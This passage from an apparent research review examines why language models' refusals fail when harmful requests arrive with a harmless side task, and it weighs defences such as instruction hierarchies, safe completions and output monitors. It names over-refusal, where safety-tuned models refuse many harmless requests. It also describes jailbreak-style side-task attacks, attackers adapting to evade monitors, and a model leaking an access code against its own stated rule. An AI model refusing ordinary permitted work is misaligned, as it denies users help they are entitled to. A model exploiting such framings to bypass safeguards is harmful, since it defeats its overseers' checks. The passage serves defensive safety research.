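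| Narrow learning | A little training in the new form restores refusal | Training on multiple-choice refusals ended compliance with new harmful questions in that format (Chen and colleagues) | Refusals of harmful requests look much alike across tasks (*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*) |

Takehi and colleagues' other proposal, focus displacement, is hard to place in this table because "attending to safety" could mean two things. Focus displacement is a form of lost recognition if attending to safety means registering the harm, but it is closer to outweighing or early commitment if it means acting on the harm.

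Outweighing and narrow learning are compatible and may describe the same failure at different stages. Training determines how heavily harm counts in each kind of prompt. If harm gets little weight in forms, even a minor side task can outweigh it. This would explain why trivial instructions reduce refusal, which is puzzling if harm has the same weight everywhere. It would also fit the higher threshold with tools, and the finding that directions related to instructions could restore refusal in Qwen3-1.7B when the ordinary refusal direction could not.

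The other three explanations probably apply in particular settings. Early commitment fits tasks that require particular letters, and perhaps the opening of a reasoning model's answer. Dilution fits long runs of tool calls and long reasoning. Lost recognition is likely when a model understands the request poorly, as with the languages Nawal and colleagues tested, or when its own reasoning makes the request seem innocent. Dilution could also cause lost recognition if enough harmless text weakened the harm signal itself.

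The general explanation that best fits the current evidence is that models often still detect harm when a side task is present, but this detection leads to refusal less reliably. The evidence comes mainly from open models, most of them small, and is clearest for tools that could carry out the harmful request, so the explanation may not hold for every harmless side task.

### Separating outweighing from dilution

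The threshold for refusal would rise whether the side task outweighs the harm or the harm has been diluted, so a higher threshold doesn't show which explanation is right. The two should differ in how they affect mild and severe requests.

Take a simplified version of the additive formula that Jaipersaud and Creager fitted:

margin = pull towards answering − harm

As before, a positive margin favours the harmful answer. Let the pull be 3, and let harm be 4 for a mild request and 8 for a severe one. A side task that outweighs harm adds to the pull, say by 2. Dilution weakens the influence of harm, say by half:

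| Condition | Margin, mild request | Margin, severe request |
|---|---|---|
| No side task | −1 | −5 |
| Outweighing: pull rises by 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Dilution: harm counts half | 1 | −1 |

Under both outweighing and dilution, the chance of a harmful answer to the mild request rises from 27% to 73%. For the severe request, it rises from under 1% to about 5% under outweighing, but to 27% under dilution. An experiment that used only mild requests therefore couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

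The experiment suggested earlier pairs requests of different severity with side tasks of different importance. It could separate the two explanations if researchers also varied the amount of harmless text. They would need the linked version, in which the model can't finish the side task without answering the harmful request. They could change the side task's importance without changing the prompt's length, for instance by saying that the planner is for a hospital rota or that nobody will use it, as long as the stated purpose doesn't make the harmful request more legitimate.

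Outweighing predicts that importance raises the margin by about the same amount at every level of severity, and that extra text makes little difference. Dilution predicts that importance makes little difference and extra text raises the margin, most of all for severe requests. If both effects occur, both patterns should appear. The prediction about severity assumes that dilution weakens the influence of the harm more than the pull towards answering. If it weakens both equally, every margin moves closer to zero, but the model never switches to favouring the harmful answer.

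## What keeps refusals in place, and at what cost?

If models detect harm without reliably acting on it, an obvious remedy is to tell them which objective comes first. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, on the theory that ordinary training never teaches a model whether safety or helpfulness has priority. Their prompt put safety first, showed a harmless request being answered and a harmful one being refused, and asked the model to write a short analysis before answering.

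Researchers tested an instruction to put safety first on 20 harmful questions, combined with 50 prompts written to get around refusals. The instruction cut the share of harmful answers from 66.4% to 3.6% for ChatGPT and from 48.3% to 3.1% for GPT-4, but only from 57.8% to 35.0% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. It is less effective on models that follow instructions poorly.

Eight of the 50 prompts resemble side tasks, because they restrict the format of the answer or wrap the request in a harmless one. On these, the stated ranking cut ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers from 56.9% to 3.8%. For GPT-4, the ranking may have worked no better than a reminder. It cut the rate from 36.9% to 10.6%, while an older defence that only reminds the model to be safe cut it to 6.2%. Each figure covers 160 answers, so GPT-4 gave about 17 harmful answers with the ranking and 10 with the reminder.

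Zhang and colleagues also trained the ranking into Llama 2. Each harmful request appeared twice in the training data, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal, and once with the opposite instruction and a harmful answer. They reasoned that a model that only ever saw one ranking could learn to ignore it. These are the percentages of harmful answers for the 13-billion-parameter model:

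| Training | All 50 prompts | The 8 closest to side tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| Plus ordinary refusals | 20.3 | 48.8 |
| Both rankings, with a written analysis | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Both rankings, no analysis | 14.4 | 48.8 |
| Safety-first ranking only, with an analysis | 8.0 | 11.9 |

Ordinary refusal training cut harmful answers to role-play prompts, which resembled the training examples, from over 90% to under 20%, but it did little for the eight prompts, as we would expect if the model had learned narrowly from those examples. Without the written analysis, the ranking did no better on the eight prompts than ordinary refusals. Zhang and colleagues say their results confirm that unclear priorities are the root cause, but these figures suggest that examining the request before answering mattered at least as much. The harmful training answers made little difference,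 and they taught the model to give harmful help whenever someone reverses the ranking.

The prompt also lowered answer quality. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 80 harmless questions against those of an older OpenAI model. Adding the prompt reduced ChatGPT's win rate from 96.3% to 87.5%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 83.8% to 63.8%.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

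Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the sources of instructions rather than the goals, with the system message first, then the user, then text returned by tools. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to follow all of them. For the conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

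The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack it had left out. It also worked much better than a system message describing the ranking, which fits the weak results that Geng and colleagues later found for system messages. However, it increased over-refusal on two tests built to probe this weakness, one of which used harmless requests that look like attacks.

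A ranking of sources can't settle a conflict within one message. Maya's question about Saturday and her demand for a complete planner both come from the user, so they have equal rank. The ranking helps only if a rule about the secret outranks both, for example because Dana put it in the system message.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states precisely how such a rule should work. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the sources of instructions from highest to lowest rank. At each step, it keeps only the responses that also satisfy the new instruction, or skips that instruction if no responses would remain. The priority is strict because no number of lower-ranked instructions can bring back a response that a higher-ranked one has excluded.

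The rule gives an awkward result for the planner. Dana's instruction rules out "party", which leaves a blank field or an invented dentist's appointment. Maya's instruction then rules out the blank, so the assistant must invent the appointment. If the company that runs the assistant has ranked honesty above both instructions, the invention is ruled out first. Dana's instruction then leaves only the blank, so the assistant leaves the field empty despite Maya's instruction. The method gives a sensible answer only when someone has written down every rule that matters.

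### Training rankings into newer models

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with the task's instructions and revised them until they were likely to succeed. Some tasks combined several rules, such as writing valid JSON (a structured data format) and never revealing the PIN. Side tasks require a similar skill, although here both rules had the same rank.

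Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training contained no requests for dangerous information, yet the model also became safer when the system message included a safety policy. Guo and colleagues report that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. In their comparison of training mixtures, however, the same full mixture has an average safety score of .957, which would mean about 4% unsafe, so the 0.7% figure may depend on the set-up.

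That comparison also shows the price of leaving harmless examples out. One part of the training data consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking about a password that the system message says isn't confidential. Higher is better in every column:

| Training data | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With harmless look-alikes | .941 | .950 | .957 | .773 |
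| Without them | .957 | .831 | .974 | .613 |

Leaving them out improved robustness and safety by less than 2 points each, but worsened over-refusal by 12 points and helpfulness by 16. Even with the full mixture, the model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Other researchers have changed what the training examples contain. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that two leading datasets, including the one from OpenAI, contain no conflicts between two goals. So they built 9,544, in which the system message and the user's message each ask the model to transform the text of the other. They measured

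conflict resistance = performance with a conflict ÷ performance without one

The score is a model's accuracy on a task with a conflict divided by its accuracy without one, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% scores 75%. Training raised the average score by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, on tasks quite unlike the training examples. Average accuracy without a conflict rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma. After training, some scores passed 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers treat as a sign of over-defence. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

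This training teaches a model to treat lower-ranked text as material to process rather than as orders. That should help with stray instructions, but it may not when processing the text is itself harmful, as with some of the translations Chu and colleagues studied.

Two further methods change how a model handles conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training reasoning models to think about how system and user instructions relate before answering. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and builds the severity of a violation into the training objective. Because the heavier penalty for violating top-level instructions is still only a weight, it makes violations rarer but does not guarantee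 that those instructions always take priority.

Harmless text can still undo a trained ranking. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma-4-31B in the system message to answer only in English, then had the user ask for French. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it whether the instructions conflicted, or whether its answer broke the rule, it was almost always right. As with harmful requests, being able to recognise the conflict didn't ensure that the model acted on it.

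### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes what counts as a good answer. Yuan and colleagues illustrate a weakness of the older approach with two differently worded questions that ask for the same information about igniting firework material. OpenAI's o3, trained in the older way, fully answered the innocent-sounding question and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the specifications even when the question sounded innocent, and pointed the user to professional standards and certified equipment.

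Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad purposes, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Because the two models differ in much besides their safety training, the team also trained a pair that differed only in that training.

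In the matched pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness improved more. For safe answers to malicious prompts, it rose by more than a point on a four-point scale because the model offered alternatives instead of only refusing. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

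Unsafe answers also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Safe-completion training removes the conflict for some requests. For others, the model no longer has to choose between answering fully and refusing, but has to judge how much detail is safe. OpenAI also loosened its policy. The earlier version treated most requests for advice on wrongdoing as forbidden, while the new one allows general information that wouldn't make the act materially easier, so some requests that used to cause a conflict are now permitted.

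A side task can rule out a partial answer. If the planner has a text field, the assistant might write "keep the evening free", which is honest, useful to Maya and vague enough to protect most of the secret. If the field is a menu with "party", "dinner", "work" and "free", the assistant can't give a partial answer. It also can't give one to a multiple-choice question that asks for only a letter. Yuan and colleagues didn't test safe completions with required formats or other side tasks.

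### Opposite rewards for thinking and answering

Kim and Kumar start from a different complaint. They found that four open reasoning models seldom explored harmful interpretations of a request, and that when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Reasoning often served as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. Their method, SEAR, rewards a model for reasoning about how to fulfil a harmful request and separately for ending with a safe answer. On harmful prompts the rewards are

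reasoning reward = harmfulness of the reasoning, up to 0.3

answer reward = 1 − harmfulness of the answer

If a classifier scores the reasoning 0.5 and the answer 0.1, the reasoning earns 0.3 and the answer 0.9. The cap removes any benefit from more extreme reasoning.

Each reward has to apply only to its own part of the text. When Kim and Kumar rewarded the whole response with the sum of the two, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. When they skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful instead, because the model made its answers safer by making the whole response safer. Separate rewards kept the answers safe while letting the model explore in its reasoning.

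They measured safety as the share of harmful requests the model withstood under two automated attacks, and compliance as the share of harmless but alarming prompts it didn't refuse. The combined score is

√((safety² + compliance²) ÷ 2)

SEAR scored .930, compared with .910 with the summed reward and .892 with a reward for the answer alone. This formula is lenient towards models that do well on only one of the two rates, since one that refused everything would still score .71. But a score of .930 is possible only if both rates are above 85%, whereas .892 would allow one to be as low as 77%.

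The result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs to stabilise it. The method is designed to fill the model's reasoning with harmful material, so a company that shows users the reasoning, or lets an agent act on it before it is complete, would need another safeguard. None of the tests included a side task.

### The price of refusing more

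Training a model to refuse more can be expensive. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* compares a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two safety-tuned versions of it, SafePATH and STAR-1. The researchers stated some harmful requests outright and left others for the model to infer from scattered information. The two middle columns show the percentage of responses that didn't fully provide the harmful help:

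| Model | Direct request | Harmful aim inferred | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Both versions would have looked perfectly safe in a test of direct requests alone, which would not have shown that they refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Those requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but people who work in medicine or security might see many. SafePATH gained much more than STAR-1 on inferred aims (48.1 points against 20.8), with similar over-refusal (39.6 points against 34.8).

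When a model infers a harmful aim, nobody has stated the harmful request openly, so this differs from a side task. But the earlier threshold example shows that a general increase in refusal would also block harmless requests if used against side tasks. In that example, the refusal threshold was 3 in plain chat and 5 with tools, so a request with a harm score of 4 got through only with tools. Lowering both thresholds by 2 would stop it, but the model would then also refuse a similar but harmless request with a score of 2.5 in plain chat. A better remedy would lower only the threshold that the side task had raised.

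### What each remedy assumes

The remedies rest on different explanations of why refusals fail, and only some have faced anything like a side task:

| Remedy | Explanation it presupposes | Tested with a side task? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating or training "safety first" (Zhang and colleagues) | Outweighing | Partly, in 8 of 50 prompts |
| Ranking sources (Wallace and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | Outweighing | With conflicting instructions, mostly from different sources |
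| Adding a missing kind of conflict (Chen and colleagues) | Narrow learning | With conflicting instructions from different sources |
| Safe completions (Yuan and colleagues) | An all-or-nothing choice causes errors | No |
| Opposite rewards (Kim and Kumar) | Early commitment | No |
| Adding a refusal option (*When Choices Become Risks*) | No room to decline | Yes, with answer formats |
| Restating the request (Takehi and colleagues) | Dilution | Yes, with tools |

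Most of the newest and most carefully measured training methods have not been tested on side tasks. The two remedies tested directly on side tasks are simple changes to the prompt, and there are no published figures for how either affects harmless requests in the same format. A remedy's success also doesn't identify the cause of the failure. For GPT-4o, for example, a safety preamble worked as well as a refusal option, although the two are based on different assumptions about the cause.

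A fair comparison would apply each remedy to the same model and test it on the same harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, with and without a side task. A remedy aimed at side tasks should close the gap in failure rates between harmful requests with a side task and those without one. A remedy that only makes the model more cautious would lower both failure rates, but the model would also refuse more of the harmless look-alikes.

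### A separate check

Developers can also leave the model as it is and have another program inspect the request or the answer. This checker only has to judge whether the entry in Maya's planner reveals the secret. It doesn't also have to fill in the planner, so it faces no conflict between the two tasks.

Kariyappa and Suh used the same model for both jobs. One monitor reads the input while the main answer is being generated, which adds little delay when there is no conflict. If it finds a conflict, it discards the answer and restarts with a warning. This monitor can't catch cases where the model identifies the rule correctly but still breaks it. In one test, a model's reasoning stated that it must not reveal an access code, but the model then included the code while rewriting its instructions as a computer program. A monitor that reads the finished draft can catch this, but it adds a step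 to every request.

Across three models, the better of the two monitors cut rule-breaking by 81% to 99%. On GPT-5.3, it cut successful attacks by 86% when the attacks were fixed in advance but by only 45% when attackers could adapt.

Guo and colleagues tested an output monitor against paid human attackers. It lowered their success rate from 11.7% of tasks (about 31 of 265) to 7.1% (19 of 268). If the monitor had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the benefit is likely but not certain. The benefits of separate safeguards also don't simply add up. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction or rewriting the output helped the original GPT-5-Mini but slightly reduced its ability. After training, such additions helped less and reduced ability more, and some left the model both less protected and less able.

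Filters also cause over-refusal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the model fails to refuse 20 of them. A filter that catches 90% of those 20 stops 18. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 harmless requests, 99 of them go unanswered.

Side tasks can also affect the filter. In tests by Chu and colleagues, filters missed far more harmful text when ordinary text surrounded it. Feng and colleagues found that the guards they tested could classify a harmful answer as safe if it began with an apology.

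Even a good filter doesn't change the model's own priorities, and it can hide a change in them. If a form raises a model's refusal failure rate from 10% to 30%, a filter that catches 90% of the failures leaves a rise from 1% to 3%. Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it without the filter gets the full 30% failure rate.
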